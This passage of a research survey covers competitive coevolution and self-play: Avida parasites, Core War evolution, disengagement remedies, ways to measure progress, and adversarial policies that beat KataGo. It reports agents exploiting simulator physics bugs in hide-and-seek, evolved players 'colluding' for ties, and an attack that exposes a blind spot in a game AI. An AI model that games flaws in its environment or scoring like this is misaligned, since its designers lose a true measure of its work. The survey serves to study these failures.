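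The hosts didn't cycle in this way because the parasites kept what the researchers call a population-genetic memory. Individual parasites came to perform four or five functions, including ones that few hosts still used, so a host that returned to an old function would have met parasites that could already infect it. To escape, hosts needed functions the population had not tried before, and these were usually more complex because the simple ones soon ran out. The challenge version removed this memory by keeping only one parasite at each step, and the gain in complexity disappeared.

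Memory alone wasn't enough, however. The frozen parasites were a diverse set from the middle of a coevolution run, and the replayed parasites changed over time, but neither responded to the current hosts. Hosts that evolved with either kind became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts with coevolving parasites. This is strong evidence that feedback between the two populations mattered, though the replayed parasites also died out more often, in 30 populations compared with 12 under coevolution.

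It is less clear that greater complexity was an improvement. Hosts with complex functions obtained no more resources than hosts with simple ones, and they might have reproduced more slowly. When the researchers started with hosts that could already perform EQU, complexity fell quickly as hosts escaped the parasites by switching to simpler functions. It then settled at about the same level as in the original runs. The parasites therefore seem to have held complexity at a level that depended partly on their continued presence.

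Hosts that had evolved with parasites could also change function more easily. Single mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in them. Nolfi and Floreano had suspected something similar in their robots. An earlier Avida study without parasites rewarded hosts for all the simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones, and EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. EQU evolved nearly as often with parasites, even though no one chose the intermediate steps.

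### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published one of the best-known examples of escalation in machine learning. They used self-play to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored a point whenever none of them was in a seeker's view and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Players could lock objects so the other team couldn't move them, and the seekers had to wait at the start while the hiders prepared. Players earned no points for using the objects.

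At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps out of reach before building their shelter.

The escalation went further than the researchers expected. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building the shelter. In other variants, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects, and seekers launched themselves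 into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Each new strategy countered an earlier one, and some of the later ones were much more elaborate than anything specified in the score. But the players improved at winning in that particular simulator, which had errors in its physics. Once seekers could exploit one of these errors to surf, hiders had to guard against surfing, so the error helped determine which strategies succeeded. When the researchers retrained the players on five other tasks, such as remembering where objects were, the players learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on only three, and the gains were modest.

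### Digital Red Queen

Digital Red Queen, the method for evolving Core War programs that Kumar and colleagues published in January 2026, makes it possible to compare programs evolved against one opponent with programs evolved against a growing history. It begins with a single program, w₀, and then works in rounds:

1. In round t, it searches for a new program that does as well as possible in battles containing all the earlier ones, w₀ to w_(t−1).
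2. The best program it finds becomes w_t.
3. That program joins the list of opponents and never changes again.

The score that guides the search in each round is

$$F(i) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{L_i(\tau)}{\sum_j L_j(\tau)}$$

N is the number of programs in the battle, and T is the number of time steps. L_i(τ) is 1 if program i is still running at step τ and 0 if it has crashed, so the survivors at each step share N/T equally. Kumar and colleagues averaged the results over 20 battles with random starting positions, each up to 80,000 steps long.

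Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps many different kinds of candidate. It sorts programs into the cells of a grid according to how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. The algorithm repeatedly picks a program from the grid, uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to modify it, and tests the result. The new program takes over its cell if the cell is empty or if it outscores the program there. Replacing the grid with a single cell, so that all programs competed for one place, made the search perform markedly worse.

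The first experiment had only one round and served as a control. The researchers ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 programs written by humans. Of these human programs, 89.1% lost to at least one of the resulting specialists, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. On average, though, each specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs. A program that the language model wrote without any evolution defeated 1.7%. Selection against a single fixed opponent was therefore very good at producing a program to beat that opponent, but most of this skill did not carry over to others.

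In the second experiment, the researchers ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs. They tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human programs and defined a winner's generality as the share it defeated or tied with. Average generality rose over the rounds. One evolved program, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, defeated 80% of the human programs and defeated or tied with about 85%. Because the human programs never changed and played no part in selecting the later winners, the rise in average generality is good evidence of lasting improvement.

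The researchers also varied how many past winners each new program had to face. With a history of ten, there were 77% fewer three-program rock-paper-scissors loops than with a history of one. But average generality rose at every history length, even when the only opponent was the previous winner. One possible reason is that every search could start from all the earlier winners, so old strategies remained available as material for new ones even when they were no longer opponents.

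Later programs also came from more search, because each round could build on the results of earlier ones. The experiment had no comparison run with the same amount of search against a single fixed opponent, so some of the gain in generality could have come from longer evolution, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

Programs from the 96 runs also behaved more and more alike, although their source code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues measured behavior by how well each program scored against every human-written program in the test set. They compare the convergence to that of birds and bats, which evolved wings separately and by different routes. The viruses that coevolved with bacteria grew apart instead, perhaps because each population adapted to its own hosts, whereas every Core War program had to survive on the same simulated computer.

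The researchers caution that this convergence is weak. It does not appear in every run and shows up only in statistics across many runs. According to their fitted curves, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Programs also changed less per round as each run went on, but this is partly expected, because a new opponent matters less when it joins a long list.

### Conditions that the successes share

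In the clearest successes, old weaknesses could still hurt a candidate. A sorting network had to handle every input, even one that had not appeared in the tests for a long time, and Avida's parasites could still infect hosts that returned to old functions. In Digital Red Queen's full version, every past winner remained an opponent. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites' memory, the gain disappeared. But Nolfi and Floreano's robots also faced the champions of the previous ten generations and still cycled, so keeping old opponents does not guarantee progress.

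The robots had no strategy that evolution could easily reach and that worked against both old and new opponents. They came closer to steady progress once the prey had a camera. Sorting networks always had such a solution, because some networks sort every input correctly. The viruses that infect *E. coli* apparently ran out of mutations that could overcome their hosts' resistance, and the arms race stopped.

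New opponents must also expose the candidates' current weaknesses. The deceptive blocks did this for rules that had passed most random tests, but Avida's frozen and replayed parasites could do it only by chance. Finally, most of the successful systems kept several kinds of candidate alive at once. Hillis spread candidates over a grid, as did Pagie and Mitchell, while Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites. In Avida, the parasites kept the hosts varied by making common types easy targets.

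No single experiment varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The conditions can also stop holding partway through a run. In 12 of the 50 coevolving Avida populations, the parasites died out, which ended the pressure on hosts to escape them. In nearly every case, this happened after the hosts had evolved one of the two most complex functions.

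## Why does the pressure to improve sometimes vanish?

In the Avida runs where the parasites died out, the hosts had no opponents left. Most coevolutionary algorithms prevent extinction by keeping each population at a fixed size, so even a side that loses every contest goes on reproducing. But its members then all have the same fitness, so selection can't favor the better ones. This failure, called disengagement, differs from over-specialisation, in which selection still acts, but on too few skills.

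The number game, in which the larger number wins, gives a simple example. Suppose that hosts with the values 48, 35 and 12 meet parasites with the values 60, 66 and 71:

| Host | Against 60 | Against 66 | Against 71 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | loss | loss | loss | 0 |
| 35 | loss | loss | loss | 0 |
| 12 | loss | loss | loss | 0 |

The best host has four times the value of the worst, yet each is equally likely to become a parent. The parasites all have a fitness of 1, so selection among them is random too. Both populations drift, changing only through mutation and luck. Since most mutations make a good candidate worse, drift usually undoes earlier progress.

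### How populations disengage

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) points out that ordinary selection can cause disengagement by removing the most informative opponents. If the example also included a parasite with the value 40, it would be the only parasite that separates the hosts, because it would lose to the 48 and beat the other two. But it would probably leave the fewest offspring, because it would win only two of its three contests while the other parasites won all of theirs.

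The risk is greater when one side has the easier task. For instance, it is easier to evolve a list that a poor sorting network fails to sort than to evolve a good sorting network. Cartlidge built such an advantage into the number game. Each individual was a string of 100 bits, all 0 at the start, and its value was the number of 1s. There were 25 hosts and 25 parasites, and each individual met five random opponents. When a host's bit mutated, it was equally likely to become a 0 or a 1, but a parasite's mutated bit became a 1 75% of the time. Without selection, the hosts would therefore drift towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75.

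In a typical run, the populations came close to the maximum of 100 and then disengaged, first for about 25 generations and later for about 250. Each time they fell back towards 50 and 75, and re-engaged only through a chance run of mutations. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' figure to 90%, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and stayed disengaged for the rest of the run.

Disengaged hosts did worse than hosts that had never coevolved. In a comparison run, Cartlidge replaced the parasites in every generation with random strings, some with few 1s and some with many. Most of these opponents were far too easy or far too hard, but a few could be beaten by some hosts and not others. The hosts in this run held steady at about 60 ones. Coevolving hosts did about 30 points better while engaged and about 10 points worse after disengaging.

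Disengagement is less common when each individual meets more opponents. Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes two versions of a Watson and Pollack experiment with populations of 25. The populations reached the maximum when each individual met 15 opponents, but periodically disengaged when each met only one. Cartlidge also found that larger populations and larger samples made disengagement rarer, though they never ruled it out.

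Disengagement can also follow success. Once every sorting network sorts every list, all lists have a fitness of zero and begin to drift. They will probably become easier to sort, and networks that develop faults may then lose no fitness. A designer who wants a perfect network should therefore save a copy when one appears.

### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed a remedy called reduced virulence, named after the harm that parasites do to their hosts. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, initially killed more than 99% of those it infected. It became less deadly over the following years because a virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread.

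In the algorithm, x is a parasite's number of wins divided by the highest number that any parasite achieved in that generation. The designer chooses a value v between 0.5 and 1, and the parasite's fitness is

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{v}\right)^2$$

The second form makes it easy to see that fitness peaks at 1 when x equals v and falls on either side.

| | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
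|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v = 1** | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| **v = 0.75** | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| **v = 0.5** | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose the best parasite wins all its contests and v is 0.75. Its fitness is then about 0.89, the same as that of a parasite that wins only half, while a parasite that wins 75% has a fitness of 1. In the earlier example, the parasite with the value 40 wins two thirds of its contests, so its fitness is now 0.99, the highest of the four. Setting v to 1 leaves the usual ranking unchanged.

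In the biased number game, typical runs with v at 0.75 stayed engaged throughout, even when 90% of the parasites' mutated bits became 1s. But the method can't re-engage populations that have already disengaged. If every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all have the same fitness, 0.89. Cartlidge started 30 runs in this state for each of three values of v, and v made no difference to how long the populations took to re-engage. It mattered afterwards, because with v at 0.75 the first parasite to lose a contest would leave more offspring than the others instead of fewer.

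When there is little danger of disengagement, reducing virulence just weakens selection. Cartlidge ran a version with a single population, which can't easily disengage from itself. The average number of 1s reached 99 with v at 1, 95 with v at 0.75, and only 75 with v at 0.5.

In a more complex test, Cartlidge evolved sorting networks with 45 comparisons for lists of 13 numbers. Each parasite was a set of 40 lists. Cartlidge ran each setting 30 times, with populations of 25 to 225. When opponents could come from anywhere in the population, v values of 0.75 and 0.5 produced significantly better networks than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. Ordinary coevolution did no better than random lists until the populations reached 100.

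When individuals lived on a grid and met only local opponents, reduced virulence did better at every population size. Cartlidge attributes this to the same lineages meeting repeatedly, which let the lists specialise in the weaknesses of nearby networks. The result is hard to reconcile with Hillis's success, since Hillis also used a grid and rewarded parasites for every failure they caused. However, Hillis's populations were far larger, and every network began with 32 good comparisons, which probably reduced the parasites' early advantage. Cartlidge calls the sorting results suggestive but not conclusive.

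### Comparing the losers with each other

Another remedy keeps the strongest opponents and looks for differences among the candidates that lose to them. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and hinges. Two creatures from different species competed for control of a box, and the algorithm removed any creature that had been defeated N times. At first, a defeat meant losing to a member of the other species. This consistently led to severe disengagement, because one species would find a fairly effective method that spread until all its members beat every opponent. Members of the other species then all lost at the same rate.

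Miconi and Channon solved the problem with what they call oblique evaluation. The algorithm picks two creatures of the same species and runs each against the same opponent. The creature with the better score wins the comparison, and the other is given a defeat. Scores depend on how far each competitor is from the box at the end. If both creatures lose to the opponent, but one finishes 20 centimetres from the box and the other two metres away, the closer one wins the comparison. Selection can therefore favor it even though its whole species is losing.

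Selection can favour the better of two losing creatures only if contests have graded scores. If the result is just a win or a loss, both losers get the same score. The algorithm also has to use the graded scores to compare members of the same species. Those members have to face the same opponent, because finishing one metre from the box against an expert may be more impressive than finishing half a metre from it against a beginner.

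Each comparison in oblique evaluation uses the results of two contests, but the algorithm can reuse one from an earlier comparison. After creatures a₁ and a₂ have both faced b₁, a new opponent b₂ faces a₂. The algorithm already has b₁'s score against a₂, so it needs only this one new contest to compare b₁ with b₂.

According to Miconi and Channon, the method eliminates disengagement in any task with continuous scores. But the designer has to define a near miss, which brings back part of an explicit fitness function. Distance from a box is a natural choice. In chess, the designer might have to count the remaining pieces, and selection could then favor players that lose slowly over players that are closer to winning.

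A selection pressure also doesn't always favor useful abilities. An older algorithm by Karl Sims scores every creature against the other species' current champion, so it too compares members of one species on the same opponent. In Miconi and Channon's experiments, this algorithm sometimes produced champions whose movements depended on sensing the opponent. A creature could beat such a champion by staying still or falling over, and would then become its own species' champion, however poor it was otherwise.

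Miconi and Channon also argue that imitating nature more closely won't solve disengagement. A species that can no longer beat any of its opponents would normally go extinct, and Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis implies that such extinctions happen all the time. They therefore expect coevolution to produce disengagement, and recommend finding and removing its causes. Oblique evaluation does this by making creatures compete for survival only with members of their own species.

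Reduced virulence was inspired by biology but resembles it only loosely. A milder myxoma virus spreads further because its host lives longer, whereas the algorithm awards extra fitness to parasites that lose. Cartlidge agrees that the biological inspiration doesn't strengthen the method's theoretical basis. Disengagement isn't exactly like extinction either. Cartlidge cites fossil evidence that predators lagged behind their fast-running prey for much of the last 60 million years, which suggests some disengagement without the predators dying out.

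### Stalemates that suit both sides

The pressure to improve can also disappear when the two sides are evenly matched. They may settle into a way of playing that never tests either of them. Ficici and Pollack (1998) called this a mediocre stable state. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still describes avoiding both this state and the collapse of one side as a key difficulty in starting an arms race.

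*Initial Experiment* describes a case from Tron, a game in which each player steers a vehicle that leaves a wall behind it and loses by crashing into a wall. Some evolved players drove in tight spirals, as far from each other as possible, and split the point for a tie. Researchers call this collusion, although the players don't need to agree or communicate. Whether it can arise depends on the rewards. If a tie is worth half a win, attacking raises a player's score only if it wins more than half of the resulting fights. A mutant that has just begun to attack will probably win less often than that, so selection removes it. If a tie were worth nothing, any chance of winning would be an improvement.

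Waters and Sheppard write in *Genetic Programming and Co-Evolution with Exogenous Fitness in an Artificial Life Environment* that Ficici and Pollack compared such states to the trenches of the First World War. Opposing soldiers developed ritual shows of force that satisfied their commanders but put nobody at much risk. Cartlidge adds that these arrangements ended when officers rotated the troops and ordered raids on enemy trenches.

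Cartlidge's own example is two populations of chess players that deliberately lose whenever they play black. Each side then wins half its games without playing well. This collusion should be less stable than the one in Tron, because a mutant that tried to win as black would still win all its games as white. The collusion can last only while such mutants are rare or too weak to win any games as black.

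Ficici and Pollack's remedy was to add a third population. The tests in their scheme face both friendly and hostile opponents, and do best when the friendly ones succeed and the hostile ones fail. If each outcome earns a point, a test that everyone passes or everyone fails earns one point, while a test that only the friendly opponents pass earns two. Cartlidge objects that the scheme is complicated and assumes that one test can be both cooperative and competitive.

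Reduced virulence can help here too, at least in a toy problem. In Cartlidge's coin-toss game, hosts and parasites are strings of 100 Hs and Ts. A parasite with more Hs is more likely to toss heads. If it does, a host must match at least 30 of the parasite's Hs to win, and if it tosses tails, the host must match at least 30 of its Ts. Cartlidge illustrated four versions with typical runs:

| | v = 1 | v = 0.5 |
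|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary scoring** | Hosts cycled between mostly Hs and mostly Ts | Hosts could match some parasites after either toss |
| **Hosts that beat the same parasite split the point** | Hosts divided into an H group and a T group and stayed there | Hosts divided into two groups, then became generalists |

Variety alone was not enough to keep the hosts improving. Splitting the point is a common way to keep a population varied, because it favors hosts that beat opponents few others can beat. With v at 1, however, it led to a mediocre stable state. The two groups together won about half their contests, but each host was almost helpless after one of the two tosses. With v at 0.5, parasites no longer gained most by being as hard to match as possible, and hosts that could cope with both tosses had a chance to evolve.

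### Why did self-play work in backgammon?

Early self-play programs often kept playing the same kinds of game and remained vulnerable to other kinds of play. In 1992, however, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to play backgammon well by having it play against itself, and a later version, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the world. Tesauro used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the network's estimate of each position towards its estimate of the next one.

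Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that the game and the self-play mattered more than the learning algorithm. They tested this by substituting one of the simplest algorithms available, a hill-climber. Their network had 3,980 weights, all zero at first. It rated every position that a legal move could lead to, and the program chose the move with the highest rating. Each generation had three steps:

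1. Add small random changes to the champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, with the same dice rolls in both games but the sides reversed.
3. If the challenger wins enough games, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

Keeping the changes to the weights small limited the damage from lucky challengers. At first a challenger had to win three games out of four, which an equally good player would do 31% of the time if the games were independent. Pollack and Blair later raised the requirement to five out of six and then seven out of eight. An equally good player would meet the last requirement only about 4% of the time.

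Pollack and Blair measured progress against Pubeval, a moderately good program that never changed and played no part in selection. The hill-climber won none of its games against Pubeval at the start, about a third after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000. The best players won about 45%. When they repeated the run ten times with the same timetable for raising the requirement that challengers had to meet, only one of the ten players was competitive. They then raised the requirement only when challengers were succeeding more than 15% of the time, and all ten new players were competitive.

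In another experiment, the champion and the challenger each played a third network, and the champion changed only if it lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. Learning started fast against a weak, fixed third network but slowed as wins became routine. It started slowly against a strong one because wins were rare. Learning went best when the current champion also served as the third network, which kept the chance of winning near 50%. A game's result distinguishes players best when a win and a loss are about equally likely, which is also a reason to reward language models for setting tasks of medium difficulty.

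Pollack and Blair explain mediocre stable states by treating learning as a game, which they call the meta-game of learning. The challenger gains by exposing a weakness, and the champion gains by avoiding changes to its weights. Good play protects a champion, but so does any style that prevents challengers from exposing its weaknesses. In chess or tic-tac-toe, a champion that always forced a draw could never lose its place. Pollack and Blair describe mediocre stable states as Nash equilibria of the meta-game.

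Pollack and Blair argue that backgammon makes such equilibria hard to reach. It has no draws, and the dice keep leading to new positions, so a champion can't confine the game to a narrow set of situations. Early mistakes also seldom decide the result. To measure this, they took positions from games that their final network played against itself, and played each one out with 200 sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85%. A player therefore can't easily throw a game by opening badly, which makes it difficult to collude by taking turns to win.

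This explanation is plausible, but Pollack and Blair didn't test it directly, for example by changing the rules of backgammon to allow draws. They also overestimated how close their players came to Tesauro's. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) reported that a 1992 network with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. Pollack and Blair's players won 40–45%, and the difference is roughly as large as that between an average human player and a world-class one.

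Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment and got no further than 41%. The network's weights were still very small when it stopped improving, so it was probably only adding up features of the board without accounting for how they interact. Tesauro agreed that it was surprising that hill-climbing worked at all, but concluded that the results didn't justify strong claims about why TD-Gammon succeeded. Tesauro's 1992 network also learned by self-play and went well past this level, so neither self-play nor backgammon itself can have stopped the hill-climber.

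## How can one tell whether a population has improved?

Pollack and Blair tested their backgammon players against Pubeval because the training contests couldn't show whether the players had improved. When players compete only with each other, their average results stay level however good they become, as in the game of tag.

With two populations, fitness can rise or fall, but a fitness curve is still ambiguous. If the predators' fitness rises, they may have improved or the prey may have become worse. If it stays level, both populations may be changing little or improving at the same rate.

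Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. In their main experiment, the predators' fitness against prey of their own generation fell during the run. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, which shows that the prey had become harder to catch. Testing whether the predators had also improved requires keeping the prey fixed and varying the predators. Against prey from the last generation, predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better than predators from generation 30,000 or earlier, so the predators had improved while their fitness was falling.

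### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that much of the confusion about progress comes from using one word for three things. In each case, a new candidate has to do better than its ancestors against some common set of opponents S. If the criterion is the average payoff, the candidate's score is

$$f_S(i) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} A(i,j)$$

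and the three kinds of progress differ only in the choice of S:

- **Local progress:** S contains the current opponents.
- **Historical progress:** S contains all the opponents met so far, past and current.
- **Global progress:** S contains all possible opponents.

They can differ, as in the earlier example of over-specialisation, where the learner (6,2) replaces its ancestor (5,5). Suppose each test checks whether one of a learner's two numbers reaches a whole-number threshold from 1 to 10, which gives 20 possible tests.

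| Tests | Passed by (5,5) | Passed by (6,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Current: first number at least 4, 6 or 7 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Current and past, where the past tests required a second number of at least 3, 4 or 5 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| All possible tests | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

This is local progress without historical or global progress. If the past tests had instead required a second number of at least 1 or 2, the new learner would have passed four of the five tests met so far and its ancestor only three. That would have been historical progress too, but still not global progress.

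Ordinary selection acts only on local progress. A designer can make selection favor historical progress by keeping past opponents in an archive. No comparable method exists for global progress, because it would require results against opponents that nobody has met. Historical progress can even reduce global progress. Miconi cites an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved robots against an archive of all past champions. These robots were better at beating opponents from their own past than robots evolved without the archive, but under some conditions they lost to those robots.

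A direct match between two candidates doesn't settle which is better either. Miconi imagines a player A that beats everyone except Z, and a player Z that beats only A. Z would win their match, but hardly anyone looking for a good player would choose it.

### Contests against past opponents

In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a way to look for progress and cycling after a run has finished. The best individual of each generation plays the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. The results are plotted as a grid of grey cells, with darker cells for clearer victories, which they called a CIAO plot, for "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents". Each row shows one individual's results against opponents from different generations, and each column shows successive individuals' results against one opponent.

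Cliff and Miller also drew the patterns they expected. With steady progress, the cells are darkest for the oldest opponents and gradually lighten towards the present. With regular cycling, diagonal bands appear, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones.

Real plots are often less clear. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published examples. Eight showed smooth progress, four were nearly uniform, and ten had an irregular pattern of lines and rectangles that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that reading by evolving two populations of rock-paper-scissors players in three ways:

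1. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move. Mutations usually made modest changes, the populations cycled about every 40 generations, and diagonal bands appeared once the researchers had blurred the image to remove small details.
2. Each player was a small program whose next move depended on its opponent's last one. Many mutations did nothing and others changed the player's behavior completely. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan.
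3. The players were the same small programs, but parents were chosen at random. The populations drifted without cycling, and the plot was again tartan.

A tartan plot therefore can't distinguish irregular cycling from an absence of selection. To separate them, Cartlidge and Bullock marked the generations in which the best player of population A mostly played paper and those in which the best player of population B mostly played rock. When parents were selected, rock in B was always followed by paper in A, although two of the eight appearances of paper in A came without rock in B. When parents were chosen at random, there was no such order. This check worked because the researchers knew which moves to look for. It may be much harder to know which events to mark in the evolution of a robot or a Go program.

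A CIAO plot uses only half of the possible contests, since no individual plays opponents from later generations. The master tournament, which Nolfi and Floreano used to test their robots, includes those contests too. The number of contests grows with the square of the number of generations, so Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used only every tenth champion from runs of 500 generations. This cut the number of contests by a factor of 100 and made long-term patterns easier to see.

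In one run, two populations of simulated creatures competed to end up closest to a box. Around generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat all 50 sampled champions of the other population, including those from later generations. Selection soon replaced it with a creature that did better against its current opponent. The other population then evolved a counter-strategy and took the lead, although the discarded champion would have beaten that strategy. The training scores could not have shown this loss, because the replacement scored higher at the time.

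### Opponents from other runs

Testing candidates against opponents from later generations gives some indication of global progress, but those opponents come from the same run, and their ancestors adapted to the candidates. In the abstract of *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), Miconi compares judging global progress by a run's own history to the machine learning mistake of testing a system on its training data. The usual remedy is a cross-test, in which candidates from one run play opponents from independent runs.

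Miconi and Channon re-examined their creatures with a cross-test, playing each sampled champion against 150 others, 100 of which came from a separate run. Several champions of one population had beaten every opponent in their own run, so the master tournament could not separate them. In the cross-test, those from around generations 340 and 360 beat almost all 150 opponents, while those from around generations 110 and 280 to 300 did much worse. The cross-test also changed the ranking of populations. A population whose champions had no perfect records in their own run did much better than one with several. A perfect record may therefore reflect the weakness of the opponents more than the strength of the champion.

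Simione and Nolfi used the same method to compare algorithms. In their plain version of coevolution, offspring replaced their parents only if they did at least as well against the current opponents. This version showed no sign of historical or global progress after 150,000 generations and five repetitions. Their main algorithm also tested candidates against opponents held back during selection, and discarded those that had improved only against the opponents they had faced. Robots from this version did better against the plain version's robots than against their own version's. Digital Red Queen used the human-written Core War programs for a similar purpose.

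However, a cross-test averages results over only the opponents that happened to evolve. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares four algorithms, describes a generally effective predator that spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth. With 40 prey champions in the test, one such opponent has little effect on the average. But if future opponents can copy that prey, the average is a poor guide to how the predator will perform against them.

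### Ratings, Nash averaging and exploitability

A single rating also hides this kind of weakness. The Elo system gives player i a rating r_i and predicts that i beats j with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

This probability is above one half exactly when i has the higher rating. Elo therefore can't represent rock-paper-scissors, where each move would need a higher rating than the one it beats. If the three moves play each other equally often, Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% chance in every contest, although each result is certain. Playing more games won't correct this error, because it comes from the form of the rating.

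Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed an alternative, Nash averaging, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It finds the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, choosing the most even mixture if there are several equilibria, and rates each player by its expected payoff against that mixture. In the earlier example, player 1 beats player 2 by 4, player 2 beats player 3 by 4, and player 3 beats player 1 by 1. The equilibrium weights are 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, and each player has an expected payoff of zero against this mixture, so all three get the same rating. Adding a copy of player 3 changed the order of the simple averages, but it leaves the Nash ratings unchanged because the two copies share player 3's original weight of 4/9. A fourth player that lost to each of the others by 1 would get a rating of −1.

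Nash averaging answers the question of how well a player does against a sensible mixture of the known players. It can't account for strategies missing from the table, and it doesn't report how badly a player can lose to the opponent that suits it least. The second quantity is exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of i is

$$E(i) = \max_j A(j,i) - v$$

where the maximum covers every possible opponent, and v is the payoff that the opponent could expect if both sides played perfectly. In a symmetric game v is zero. If wins count as 1 and losses as −1, someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper always wins. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, and an even mix has none. If the three players in the example were the only possible ones, player 1's exploitability would be 1 and that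 of the other two would be 4, though Nash averaging rates them all the same.

Finding the best opponent is usually impossible in a large game such as Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent specifically to beat a given player, and whatever it gains is a lower bound on the player's exploitability. A successful attack proves that the player has a weakness, but if the attack fails, the player may still have one that the attacker was not good enough to exploit.

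### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran such an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on a single high-end graphics processor. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" per move measures the amount of search.

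The researchers trained their own network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo:

1. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it had no reason to imitate KataGo.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights.
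3. It first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more. Each step up came when it was winning often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing when that could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

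They repeated the attack on the protected version and got a different adversary. This one induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also beat KataGo without the protection:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

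At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home equipment. The last two percentages are rough because they rest on 50 games each, but search clearly reduces the problem without removing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

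This adversary loses to human amateurs, even though training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The results therefore form a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, those professionals would beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. An Elo rating based on games against people would put the adversary far below KataGo and predict that it would almost never beat KataGo.

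The loop also complicates the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rarer as skill increases. The loop includes KataGo, even though the picture suggests that contests involving such a strong player would be mostly transitive. The strategy that completes the loop is weak, and no sensible player would have included it in a sample of experts.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since used the strategy against several more Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The adversary had therefore found a misunderstanding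 that people could recognise and exploit, not just a freak sequence of moves.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

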